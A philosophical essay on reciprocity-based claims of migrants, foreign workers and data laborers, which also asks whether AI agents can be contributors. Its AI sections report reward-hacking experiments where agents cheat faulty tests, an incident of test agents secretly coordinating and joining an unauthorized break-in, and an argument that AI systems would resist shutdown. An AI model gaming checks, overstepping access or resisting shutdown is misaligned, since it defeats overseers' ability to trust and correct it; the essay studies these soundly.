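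A defender of Sangiovanni might answer that both men sustain B's laws and not A's, so their claims are against other people in B. But Alan takes part in B's scheme too, since he profits from its property law every day. If those who profit from other people's compliance owe them a fair return, Alan owes one, wherever he lives. The simplest way for B to collect it would be to tax the mine properly. Alan could hardly object that he is a foreigner, since B's police protect the mine even though he is one.

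The same answer works better for Alan's neighbors in A, who benefit from the mine only through his taxes. If he pays 3 million a year into a budget of 300 billion, his share is 0.001 percent. Heaney can say that Sangiovanni doesn't make equality depend on how much people contribute. But then a factory owner in Osaka who buys the engineer's valves would have a claim to equality with the French, because some of what he pays her ends up in the French treasury. More plausibly, contributors must also bear burdens that the scheme's rules assign to them, as Samira does in France and Bernardo does in B. Heaney therefore gives good reasons to think that Alan has obligations in B, but weaker reasons to think that his fellow citizens do.

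Heaney also considers the objection that Alan and Bernardo's relationship is merely economic. He replies that competition among investors for B's minerals helps to keep B's institutions weak. If this is true, Bernardo has a serious complaint, but it is about harm, and he would have it even if he had never worked in the mine.

The other objection is that a tax on foreign profits might drive Alan away and leave Bernardo worse off. Heaney answers that taxing the rich in the nightwatchman state could also discourage investment, and that Sangiovanni's theory is about what people owe because of their relations, not what would produce the best results. This answer seems right about whether Alan owes anything. But if the tax closed the mine, Bernardo would have neither a wage nor a fair return, so the danger matters to how high the tax should be.

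### Buying from a dictator

Heaney's second argument is about what governments buy. A democracy called Demokratia buys minerals from a dictatorship called Autocratistan and uses them to provide its own citizens with basic collective goods. The people who work in Autocratistan's mines and refineries obey its laws, which helps keep the minerals coming. They get few such goods themselves, and Demokratia's money strengthens the government that withholds them. Heaney compares these workers to disabled citizens who help sustain a society whose public spaces they can't enter.

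He also considers the objection that Demokratia's citizens would have the necessities without this trade, which only lets them pursue more ambitious plans. He replies that Sangiovanni never specifies what a plan of life requires, and that the miners help sustain life in Demokratia in any case.

Demokratia's money went to the dictator, so the claim that it has already paid fails for a simpler reason than the same claim did with Alan. Heaney quotes the political theorist Shmuel Nili, who says that such rulers sell resources without the consent of the people whom everyone formally recognizes as the owners. In the same way, a woman who buys a stolen bicycle hasn't paid its owner.

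However, the owner can ask only for the bicycle or its price, not for a share of the buyer's salary. Similarly, the people of Autocratistan may have a strong claim to the value of their minerals without having a claim to be as well off as people in Demokratia. Heaney mentions a possible argument for merging the two states but doesn't pursue it. He concludes that Demokratia should pay the people of Autocratistan for the way its dealings hold them back. That is a considerable demand, but it is closer to paying a debt or compensating for an injury than to the equality that Sangiovanni thinks fellow citizens owe one another.

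### People who stay out

If most foreigners contribute to France at all, they do so only by refraining from certain acts. Minh owns a machine shop in Hanoi and could easily copy the engineer's valve, but he respects her patent. Ibrahim, who lives in Niger, could earn many times more in Lyon, but he has never tried to enter France without a visa. Both follow rules that benefit people in France, and both give something up to do so. The hungry man counted as a contributor for the same reasons.

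Foreigners who respect a country's patents and borders don't necessarily get equal value in return, even when the same rules apply to both sides. The French aren't allowed to copy Minh's designs, and they can't settle in Niger without permission either. But patents are worth more to a country that has a lot of them, and closed borders are worth more to a country that many people want to enter. Calling this an equal exchange is like saying that the police protect the engineer and her poorest neighbor equally.

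Sangiovanni can answer that these rules provide only a small part of what people need, so they create only a modest obligation. For example, France might owe Minh's country cheaper licenses for medicines, but not equal incomes. This fits his view that obligations weaken as people share fewer institutions. The number of people who make a sacrifice also matters. Someone who has no wish to leave Niger gives up nothing by staying, and someone who stays only out of fear of the border guards may not be cooperating.

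The philosopher Arash Abizadeh, responding to Carens, argues that if duties to foreigners inside a state limit its right to control its borders, duties to foreigners outside must limit that right too. Ibrahim's case suggests one such duty. If France expects him to respect a border that costs him most of what he could earn, he can reasonably expect something from France in return, though not necessarily a visa.

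### Moving within the European Union

Citizens of EU countries are mostly free to live and work in one another's countries. Sangiovanni places the EU between a state and the wider world. He works out what its members owe one another for submitting to common rules by imagining what insurance they would choose if they knew the risks of integration but not who would bear them.

In Ferrera and Bauböck, Sangiovanni applies the idea to free movement. Even if migration within the Union benefits people on average, new arrivals may push down wages in one town or crowd its schools, while another country loses its doctors. The people who bear these burdens help to make free movement possible for everyone else, so they have a claim to compensation. So do people who would like to move but can't, perhaps because they have relatives to care for. Sangiovanni thinks meeting these claims would require much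 more sharing than the Union has now, though far less than a European welfare state.

A person who does move joins the new country's scheme. In the same volume, Frank Vandenbroucke describes a Pole working in Belgium. The Belgian government receives the same contributions and taxes from her employment as from a Belgian's, and she has the same right to benefits if she falls ill or loses her job. This also protects Belgians, because employers can't undercut them by hiring Poles on Polish terms. But Vandenbroucke would let Belgium refuse social assistance, under carefully defined conditions, to someone who moved there only to claim it. That person's own country would be responsible instead.

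Many theorists, including Sangiovanni, would also make new arrivals wait before they can claim benefits without having worked. Efthymiou (2019) reconstructs their reasoning in *EU migration, out-of-work benefits and reciprocity*. People jointly sustain a state by paying its taxes, obeying its laws and taking part in its politics, and those who do so owe one another equal access to its protections. New arrivals haven't yet done enough to count among them.

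Efthymiou argues that this leads to a dilemma. Inês, a thirty-year-old from Portugal, has just come to Lyon to look for work. Hugo, who is French, has just turned eighteen and has never had a job. If obeying the law or being able to contribute later is enough, Inês qualifies as soon as she arrives. If only work and taxes count, Hugo has to wait too, along with many of the citizens who most need help. Average contributions don't favor Hugo either, since Dorte Sindbjerg Martinsen and Martin Seeleib-Kaiser, also in Ferrera and Bauböck's volume, both report that EU migrants pay more into their host countries' budgets than they take out.

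Hugo has obeyed French law for years and Inês hasn't, but that difference has nothing to do with his citizenship. A French citizen who grew up in Montreal and arrived on the same day as Inês would have contributed no more than she has. A short waiting period could therefore be fair if it applied to such citizens too. Efthymiou suggests that during that period, some of the taxes EU migrants pay could support those among them who are out of work.

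He also says, sensibly, that seasonal workers like Farid belong to a scheme only for the months they spend in it, but should keep the pension they earn in those months after they return home.

Efthymiou doesn't extend immediate access to people from outside the Union, partly because their governments haven't agreed to open their own countries in return. Reciprocity between governments may explain why Inês can move to Lyon more easily than an American can. But it wouldn't justify treating Samira worse than her coworkers, because she has done as much as they have, whatever the Moroccan government has agreed to.

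### What contribution can earn

Contributors might claim fair pay, social insurance, equality, a vote or membership. Reciprocity supports fair pay for anyone who works, including Bernardo and Lucía, wherever they live and however long they have been there. It also supports social insurance for anyone who has to pay for it. These two claims are the easiest to defend because they don't require Sangiovanni's controversial step from a fair return to an equal one.

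If that step succeeds, Samira has the same claim to equality that a citizen has, and Farid has one for the months he spends in France. Bernardo has a claim on the people who profit from B's laws, including Alan.

It is less clear that contributing entitles migrants to vote. A passenger who has paid her fare is entitled to a seat, but not to help set next year's fares. Klosko's equal participation rule gives a reason to let contributors vote. Under that rule, Samira should be able to vote in France because she has to help pay for its army. Perhaps Farid should too, even if he will be in Tunisia when the new parliament meets. Walzer's argument also gives Samira a vote, but because she lives under French law rather than because of what she pays.

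Reciprocity does least to support membership, by which I mean a secure right to stay and belong. Suppose France gave Samira everything she had earned, including her pension and an equal share of what she had helped to produce, and then deported her to Casablanca. It would have returned what she contributed, but she would still have lost her home and most of her friends. Her mother, who joined her ten years ago and has been too ill to work, would lose just as much. Carens can explain why both should be able to stay. A reciprocity theorist could say that the mother has at least obeyed the law, but that seems a strange reason for letting her keep her home, and nobody would ask for such a reason in Jonas's case.

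## Whether AI systems can take part in the scheme

Suppose the engineer installs an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, to run her order book. It answers customers, buys steel and plans the shifts, and within a year her factory sells twice as many valves. Samira has claims on the people of France because she helps to sustain the country, regardless of her citizenship. The agent operates under the same laws and may add more to French tax revenue than she does. If contributing is what gives someone these claims, perhaps the agent has them too, and perhaps it owes something in return for the roads and courts its work depends on.

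The agent's case raises the question of whether contributing is enough to give someone claims on their fellow citizens, whereas Jonas's case was about whether contributing is necessary.

### Tools and contributors

The factory's lathe also raises tax revenue, but nobody owes it anything. If a neighbor lends the firm his van, the firm should thank the neighbor. In both cases, a person contributes through a machine. Much of what the agent produces likewise comes from the engineer who bought it and the many people whose work went into it. To be a contributor itself, the agent would have to do something that the van doesn't.

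Some philosophers think we should ask what humans and nonhumans do together, not what a machine is like inside. They hold that cooperation comes in degrees and that partners don't have to be equals or have the same capacities. Rawls held that questions of distributive justice arise among those who share a cooperative scheme. If animals and machines already take part in such schemes with us, these philosophers see no good reason to leave them out of those questions.

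This approach avoids the long dispute about whether machines could be conscious, and the engineer does now depend on the agent as much as on Samira. But the engineer also depends on the lathe and on the river that cools it. If all of these cooperate with her, cooperation doesn't explain why anyone would owe them a return. Defenders of the approach can say that the river cooperates very little and the agent a great deal. But the agent presumably cooperates more because it can follow instructions and respond to what others do, so we are asking about its capacities after all.

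### Rules that cost something to keep

AI agents can follow rules, even long and complicated ones. Under fair play, though, contributors also give something up to follow the rules, and they could usually gain by breaking them. Economists study such situations with public goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one played by groups of seven language models, the programs behind chatbots. In each of 15 rounds, every model received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. If all seven models shared one pool, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the model that contributed it.

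The models could also join a group whose members received 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. If they all kept those extra tokens, each member finished the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, averaged 5.4 and contributed five or fewer about 69 percent of the time. Both models are now old, so the contrast is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

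Even Llama may have given nothing up. People in such experiments usually take home money, so a player who contributes may have less to spend, but Llama has no spending to cut back. The instructions describe a situation in which contributing is costly, and the model produces a choice that fits the description. The same doubt arises at the factory. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists immunity to fatigue and a likely lack of conscious experience among the ways in which AI systems differ from human partners. When Samira works through the night to finish an urgent order, she loses sleep and an evening with her mother, whereas the agent runs every night without losing either.

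Groups of models also seem to handle free riding differently from groups of people. People contribute more when they can fine one another, roughly twelve tokens more in the final round of one such game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among language models of any size tested. The models tended to fine the most conspicuous contributor, starting in the first round, when they had no history to respond to. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) found that cooperation among models faded over ten rounds unless some of them contributed steadily. Cooperation stopped fading when a tenth of the group did so, and grew when a fifth did.

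*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates what can happen when people can leave contributing to machines. A population of players evolved over thousands of generations, with artificial agents replacing some of each player's neighbors. (Michigan State University's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, calls these players human, but no people took part.) In one version, each player controlled whether the agents around it contributed. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves. In another version, the agents always contributed, but this didn't make the players more willing to contribute.

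Players became more cooperative only when the agents copied them. In a group of five, each member gets back a fifth of the pool, so a player who contributes one token recovers it only if the pool is multiplied by at least five. If half of a player's four neighbors copy it, its token brings in two more. The player then gets back a fifth of three tokens' worth, and recovers its token once the multiplier reaches about 1.7. Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could use this result in setting rules for AI, for instance in self-driving cars. But the copying agents change a player's payoff from defecting, as a fine would. This does not make them parties to a fair exchange, so players owe them nothing in return.

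### Agents that learn to cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked AI agents to solve programming problems. One of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, the agents' behavior depended heavily on what they saw other agents do.

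When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

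Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 agents did the same when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning had much less effect once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. According to tbreak, research agents at Google DeepMind split in a similar way when some found they could get credit for fake proofs. About 24 percent audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

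Such agents may still have obligations. Vaid points out that people also break rules more often when they see signs that others have broken them, and a passenger who stops buying tickets because her friends have stopped is still a free rider. If so many riders stop that hardly anyone is paying, she may have an excuse, because fair play requires her only to match what others do. Vaid's agents didn't have this excuse, because the rule protected whoever wanted working code, and a teammate's cheating didn't make faulty code more acceptable to that person.

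The experiments provide evidence about whether an agent can keep a rule when circumstances change, an ability that anything with obligations would need. An agent that complies when alone and cheats in company seems to lack this ability, at least for rules of this kind. But even perfect compliance would not show that an agent has obligations, since a good lock stays shut whoever pulls on the door without owing this to the people inside.

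### What an agent could gain or accept

Someone who owes a return must also have benefited. Most of the goods that Klosko thinks everyone needs would be useless to the engineer's agent, which doesn't breathe or age. It does need electricity, and police to keep thieves away from its computers. But the lathe needs these things too. When we say that oil is good for the lathe, we mean that it helps the lathe do what its owner wants.

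Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, consider the objection that it isn't good for a spreadsheet to calculate a profit instead of a loss, so nothing could be good for a more complicated program either. They reply that this assumes a disputed theory, on which a life can go well or badly only through feelings. An artist might care about her work and not at all about her own happiness. By her own standards, her life goes well if her work does. A future AI system might similarly have lasting aims, revise them over time, and do well or badly by its own standards without feeling anything.

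The artist isn't an ideal example because she has feelings, even if she ignores them when she judges how her life is going. It is hard to imagine her work failing without imagining her disappointment. But even if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a system could have a good of its own, the engineer's agent has no aim except to run the order book well. If the engineer reassigned it to the payroll, it would pursue that instead, and no plan of its own would be set back.

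Simmons would add that the agent must have accepted the benefit willingly and knowingly. The knowledge condition is easy to meet, since a language model can explain in detail how public money maintains the electricity grid. Willingness is harder to establish, because a company could train a model to say that it is glad to work in exchange for electricity, and could as easily train another to say that it resents the arrangement. Even if sincere, approval that the company chose wouldn't show that the model had accepted the electricity willingly.

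Anthropic has acknowledged part of this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic compares Claude to an employee there, but admits that Claude doesn't consent as a human does, can't quit like one and isn't paid. It also raises the question of what Claude and Anthropic owe each other, but leaves it open.

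Anthropic's constitution asks a good deal of Claude, but not mainly as repayment. It asks Claude, for now, to generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. That would be a good reason even if Anthropic had never done anything for Claude, so it doesn't depend on fair play.

Arneson and Klosko hold that people can owe a return for some goods they never accepted, and a defender of machine obligations might extend this to the electricity an AI agent uses. But the company that built the agent also created its need for electricity. Parents don't acquire a right to their children's labor by feeding them, and a company seems to be in no better position when it powers an agent it built. If the agent were able to owe anything, the taxpayers who maintain the grid would have a better claim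 against it than the company, because they didn't build it.

### Persons who feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from Rawls's view that anyone with the two moral powers is a full and equal member of society. Both powers are necessary for fair cooperation, because someone without a conception of the good would have nothing to gain by cooperating, and someone without a sense of justice couldn't be expected to keep to fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

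The sense of justice looks like the harder of the two for a machine, because Rawls requires people to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to require the right inner motive. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Rawls cares about motives because he wants to exclude people who comply only while it suits them, so the test is whether someone would keep to the principles even if they stood to gain by breaking them. We could test a machine for this more thoroughly than a person. For example, we could put it in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it treats the losing side differently.

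They also argue against simply adding sentience to Rawls's requirements. Nobody can prove to a determined skeptic that they have experiences, so demanding this proof would be unfair to machines and insulting to people. They conclude that a machine with both powers would be a person and, in Rawls's phrase, a "self-authenticating" source of valid claims.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system qualifies. Language models have learned a great deal of moral philosophy but apply it inconsistently when they act, and the two deny that comparable human failings excuse this. Vaid's results support them, since the same model went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating when one entry in a shared file changed. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but keeping one rule in one kind of task is far less than Rawls has in mind. A person also has to persist long enough to have commitments,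 and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call it "fanciful" that today's systems could pursue a conception of the good over a life. They doubt that future systems will acquire Rawls's two moral powers by accident. Someone would have to design them that way, so we can still ask whether anyone should.

If someone does, the new person would not automatically have a claim to equality with the French, any more than a Peruvian with both moral powers does. It would first have to help sustain France. But if it obeyed French law even when breaking it would have served its own aims better, and paid taxes that it would rather have spent on those aims, it would be doing what Samira does. Sangiovanni would then have no obvious reason to deny it the equality that he thinks contributors owe one another.

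This result is awkward for him because a program that felt nothing would have an egalitarian claim on the people of France, while Jonas, who feels pain and comfort, would have only a claim to humane treatment. Jonas's case already gave us grounds to doubt that contributing is what entitles anyone to equality. This result may be a better reason to reject that idea than to deny that the program is a person, though many people will draw the second conclusion.

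Equality would also mean something different for such a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that we can't simply extend our existing principles to machines, because those principles assume that people have similar needs and need one another. The program might never need a hospital, and it might survive for centuries. Rawls thought of justice as a solution for people who are roughly equal in power and depend on one another's cooperation. If the program didn't need our cooperation, it might be able to treat us fairly but have no reason of its own to join the scheme.

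### The case against

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he also considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

His first claim doesn't count against Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who assume for the sake of argument that the machines feel nothing. His second is about the effects of training models in a certain way. It may be a good reason not to build machines with a conception of their own good, but it doesn't show that such machines would have no claims if we built them, just as a landowner's fear of an uprising doesn't show that his tenants have no rights. Suleyman's warning does have some force for now, because if no existing system has claims of this kind, training models to insist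 on them would create a danger without protecting anyone.

Pope Leo XIV denies that AI systems could have the first moral power. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote, he writes that they lack a moral conscience "since they do not judge good and evil". Catholic World News reported that in October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

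The second point matters even to someone who rejects the first. Suppose the engineer's agent underreports her sales, and she pays 200,000 euros less tax than she should. If the agent were a member of the scheme with its own share of the burden, she could say that it had cheated and that she hadn't. She would still have the money, and the agent would have nothing anyone could take. Personhood doesn't have to work this way, since corporations are legal persons and courts can still hold their directors responsible for some of what they do. But a company that profits from an agent's misconduct has an interest in blaming the agent.

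### Lesser claims

A machine might have some claims on others without being a person. In *Robot rights in joint action*, Löhr (2022) looks at what people can demand of one another when they act together. If Arnold and Anita go for a walk and he gets too far ahead, she can tell him to slow down, and he owes it to her in particular to do so. If he wanders off without a word, she is entitled to an explanation. Löhr thinks Anita would keep these entitlements even if she turned out to have no conscious experience, and he asks why a robot that behaved just like her should have fewer.

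Löhr's argument depends on what praise and criticism are for. We criticize partners to let them know what we need in order to go on cooperating, and we praise them to encourage them to continue. If praise and criticism serve the same purposes with a robot, Löhr sees no reason to think that we misuse the words. The robot would have to be able to tell justified from unjustified criticism, and to refuse. A robot helping to build a house, for example, could warn its partner that it would stop if he kept buying the wrong wood. Löhr doesn't claim that such robots already exist.

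But criticizing a robot might help get the house built even if no one has wronged anyone. When the engineer changes Samira's shift at short notice, the engineer should apologize because Samira had made plans. If the engineer reschedules a robot, an apology might help them coordinate, but so might a "resume" button. Löhr says only that his assumption about what these words mean isn't implausible.

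Löhr's view resembles Hart's, since both base rights on taking part in a joint activity. But Hart started from people's equal natural right to be free, and a robot without that freedom would have none to give up by following the rules. Löhr's robot would also have only modest entitlements, since it could demand the right wood and an explanation for a delay, but not a share of the house.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend rights worth much more, without asking what machines deserve. They consider future systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Suppose such a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals. The owner would prefer one that shares 80 percent, and so has a reason to switch the first off. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives the owner a further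 reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

Threatening to punish an AI system that already expects its owner to switch it off would add little. Promising never to switch it off wouldn't help much either, because the system would have no reason to believe the promise. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then offer a system computing power in exchange for something like a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and together the bargains would make continued peace worth more to both sides than victory.

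Even if this would work, it isn't an argument from fairness. It would justify giving rights to a dangerous system that had never contributed anything, but not to a harmless one that had served people well for years. It resembles Gauthier's theory in this respect, in which people with nothing to bargain with are entitled to nothing. The peace would also be the kind Rawls thought unstable, because it would last only as long as both sides needed to trade.

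Still, these rights might help turn machines into contributors. A system that owned computing power and wanted it for its own purposes could pay taxes out of it, leaving less for those purposes. That would be much more like a sacrifice than anything Llama did with its tokens.

### How people treat machine partners

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how people now treat AI partners. Their 1,152 participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and knew whether they were playing with people or machines. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, often promising to cooperate. The researchers instructed some machines to be selfish, some to be cooperative, and some to be fair, which meant balancing their own interest with the common one while slightly favoring their own.

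People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Only the fair agents overcame it, with people cooperating with them about as much as with humans even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. People cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents than with other people, although these agents always kept their promises. In general, participants broke their own promises more often to machines than to people.

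Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), reviewing such research in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, distinguish responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to return it. People may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return, and some studies have found that they feel less guilty about exploiting one. Whether partners are labeled human or AI may matter less in larger groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when players saw only anonymous totals, the group's behavior predicted whether they cooperated, but the label did not.

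None of this settles whether people owe machines anything, because exploiters often feel no guilt. The employers who housed guest workers in barracks may have felt none. But if fair play applied to the machines in this experiment, the cooperative agents would have had the strongest claim to something in return, because they always did their part. Participants who took advantage of them either acted unfairly or correctly saw that the agents could not be treated unfairly. The second explanation seems more likely, since the agents had no use for what they lost. The success of the fair agents is consistent with it, because people had a practical reason to be more careful with a partner that might not cooperate.

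### Copies

Suppose someone builds an agent with the two moral powers, its own aims, and property it would rather keep. It moves its computers to the valley where the hundred households built the flood barrier. The barrier protects the agent, so it seems to owe 50 like nearly everyone else. It then makes 100 copies of itself to finish urgent work. If each copy is a new member, the 101 agents owe 5,050 between them and can outvote the households. If they count as one member, they owe 50 and have one vote, although each copy may by now have different memories and want different things.

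By the end of the week the agent has merged with half of the copies and deleted the rest. If each copy owed 50, it is unclear who should pay. A deleted copy's debt would disappear unless it passed to the original, which never had the extra protection itself. The original might also restore a version of itself saved before the barrier existed, and this version could truthfully say that it remembered no barrier and had promised nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the same difficulty about elections, where "one person, one vote" requires knowing how many persons there are.

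Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, observes that human institutions often rely on lasting identities. People usually meet this condition. When Farid comes back from Tunisia each spring, he has the same pension record and the same reputation among his coworkers. If an operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new name, a bad reputation does little harm, and obligations and penalties become harder to enforce. Free riding also becomes easier, because an agent can use what others provide and disappear before its turn to contribute.

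Törnberg opens with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate with one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, developed shared conventions and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Simmons used the example of bank robbers to question whether a scheme must be just, and the agents resemble those robbers because they seem to have had rules and a division of labor, though for a bad purpose. But a robber who cheats his partners can expect them to retaliate. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an agent that OpenAI could delete and restart with no memory of what it had done.

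Part of this problem is practical. A state could require every agent to have a registration number and its operator to leave a deposit, which the state would keep if the agent misbehaved. Törnberg proposes something similar for scientific journals that accept papers written by AI agents. Operators would earn credits when their agents reviewed other papers and spend them to submit their own. He thinks identifiable operators should be held accountable, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

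The other part is deciding who owes what when one agent becomes many. Companies can also split and merge, and the law has rules for dividing their debts. We could use similar rules to decide whether the 101 agents in the valley owe 50 or 5,050. But we accept such rules for companies partly because the people behind a company chose to split it and will bear the loss. If the copies are persons themselves, we can't divide their votes and debts in whatever way is convenient. Anyone who wants to build an artificial person that could belong to a scheme therefore has good reason to give it one continuous life and no means of copying itself.

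The engineer's agent is not such a person. The engineer decides how many copies of it to run and keeps what they earn, so if they use the roads and the courts, she should pay. She should also pay more than before, because she now sells twice as many valves under laws that Samira and everyone else still have to obey.

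## What is owed to people whose work goes into AI systems

The engineer's agent can write a tactful letter to an unhappy customer because a company trained the language model behind it on a vast amount of text that other people wrote. Data workers labeled examples for the model and corrected its answers. Users' conversations may have helped improve it, and taxpayers funded some of the research behind it. All these people might ask for something in return, whatever the agent itself could claim.

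Most people whose work goes into AI systems own no part of the companies that build them, and many live outside the countries that tax those companies. Adaeze is a novelist in Lagos, and Youssef labels pictures in Cairo for American clients. If an American AI company makes a fortune, an American novelist may at least get better public services from the taxes it pays, but Adaeze and Youssef won't.

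### Books written for readers

Adaeze wrote her novel for readers and hoped to earn royalties. She wasn't following a common rule about producing text for machines, and she gave nothing up for the model. The company's gain from her work looks like a by-product, like the light that reaches the street when shopkeepers light their own windows for security.

But people walking home can hardly avoid the light, whereas a company has to go and collect the books. In this respect it resembles Jones, who refused to help dig the well and then went there every night for water. The company might also be exploiting a scheme, though not one for training machines. Copyright law forbids copying books without permission, and many readers pay for books they could easily pirate. Hart never considered such a case, but his principle seems to imply that a company that downloads pirated books is free riding on people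 who keep the rule.

An American court made a similar distinction in a case involving Anthropic. It found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between the company and a group of authors and publishers. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them.

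The $3,000 is therefore compensation for a broken rule, not a return for a contribution. Under that ruling's reasoning, a company that bought one secondhand copy of Adaeze's novel could train a model on it and owe her nothing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payment was too small.

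Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that training is wrong, at least for image generators, because it involves an unethical kind of labor theft. If so, artists have a complaint that doesn't depend on any cooperative scheme. A company might reply that Adaeze also learned to write from other people's novels, some of them borrowed from a library, and that nobody thinks she owes those novelists a share of her royalties. One difference is that a model can produce a thousand imitations of a writer's work within days, and she can't. But this difference supports a complaint about harm from competition, which Adaeze would have even if the model had learned to write without her work.

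Even if authors are owed a return, it is hard to say how much. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose paying copyright owners in proportion to their contribution to what a model generates. Their measure combines the model's probabilities with methods from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups might divide what they gain together. In their experiments, it identified the sources most relevant to a generated artwork.

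This could work well for a painter when a customer asks for a picture in her style. But Adaeze's novel is one of a great many texts that taught the model ordinary English. Removing her book alone would barely affect the model, though it would be useless if all those texts were removed, so a proportional rule would presumably pay her almost nothing. The same problem arose with the engineer, who needs the poor of France as a group but wouldn't notice if one of them moved away.

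Payment can also shift artists' income from selling their work to supplying training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two photographers' pictures alongside images from an AI system trained on those pictures. If the platform pays nothing for training, it must keep the weaker photographer's sales high enough that she stays, because she would take her pictures with her if she left. If it has to share its AI revenue with her, she stays even when nobody buys her photographs. The platform then raises the price of photographs, and all her customers switch to AI images.

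The photographer earns more than before, so she has little to complain about if a fair return is only a matter of income. But the professionals in Ontario thought that full citizenship meant having something worthwhile to offer other people, and she might well feel the same about her pictures. She also has bargaining power that Adaeze lacks, since Adaeze can't withdraw a novel that has already been used to train a model.

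*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) found that all the creative workers in its sample wanted pay if their work trained a model. It suggests that unions or professional associations could set standard royalties, but that pay without consent may not be enough for personal projects. Such agreements would give creative workers clearer claims than reciprocity does, because both sides would know in advance what the work was for.

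### Paid by the task

Youssef's labels are not a by-product, because he follows detailed instructions, gives up his evenings, and does the work only because someone wants it for a model. The company can reply that it has already paid him, as Alan said of Bernardo, so the question is whether the pay is fair.

*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that data workers there earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the country's average of $1.01. But they spent only about twelve hours a week on the platforms and made about $59 a month, less than half the monthly minimum wage. Their incomes are low both because they get little work and because each task pays little. Financial necessity was the main motive given by 83 percent of them.

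WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 data workers in Kenya. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, though the law doesn't guarantee it to them. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what WageIndicator estimates a self-employed worker needs to cover living costs and work expenses such as power and internet access. Women also worked an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. The sample is small, and the workers volunteered for it during mass layoffs, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

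Scale AI, which supplies labeled data to other companies, told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites workers in the Philippines who say Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum. Even if the company is right, the Kenyan survey suggests that a worker can earn the minimum wage and still be unable to pay her bills.

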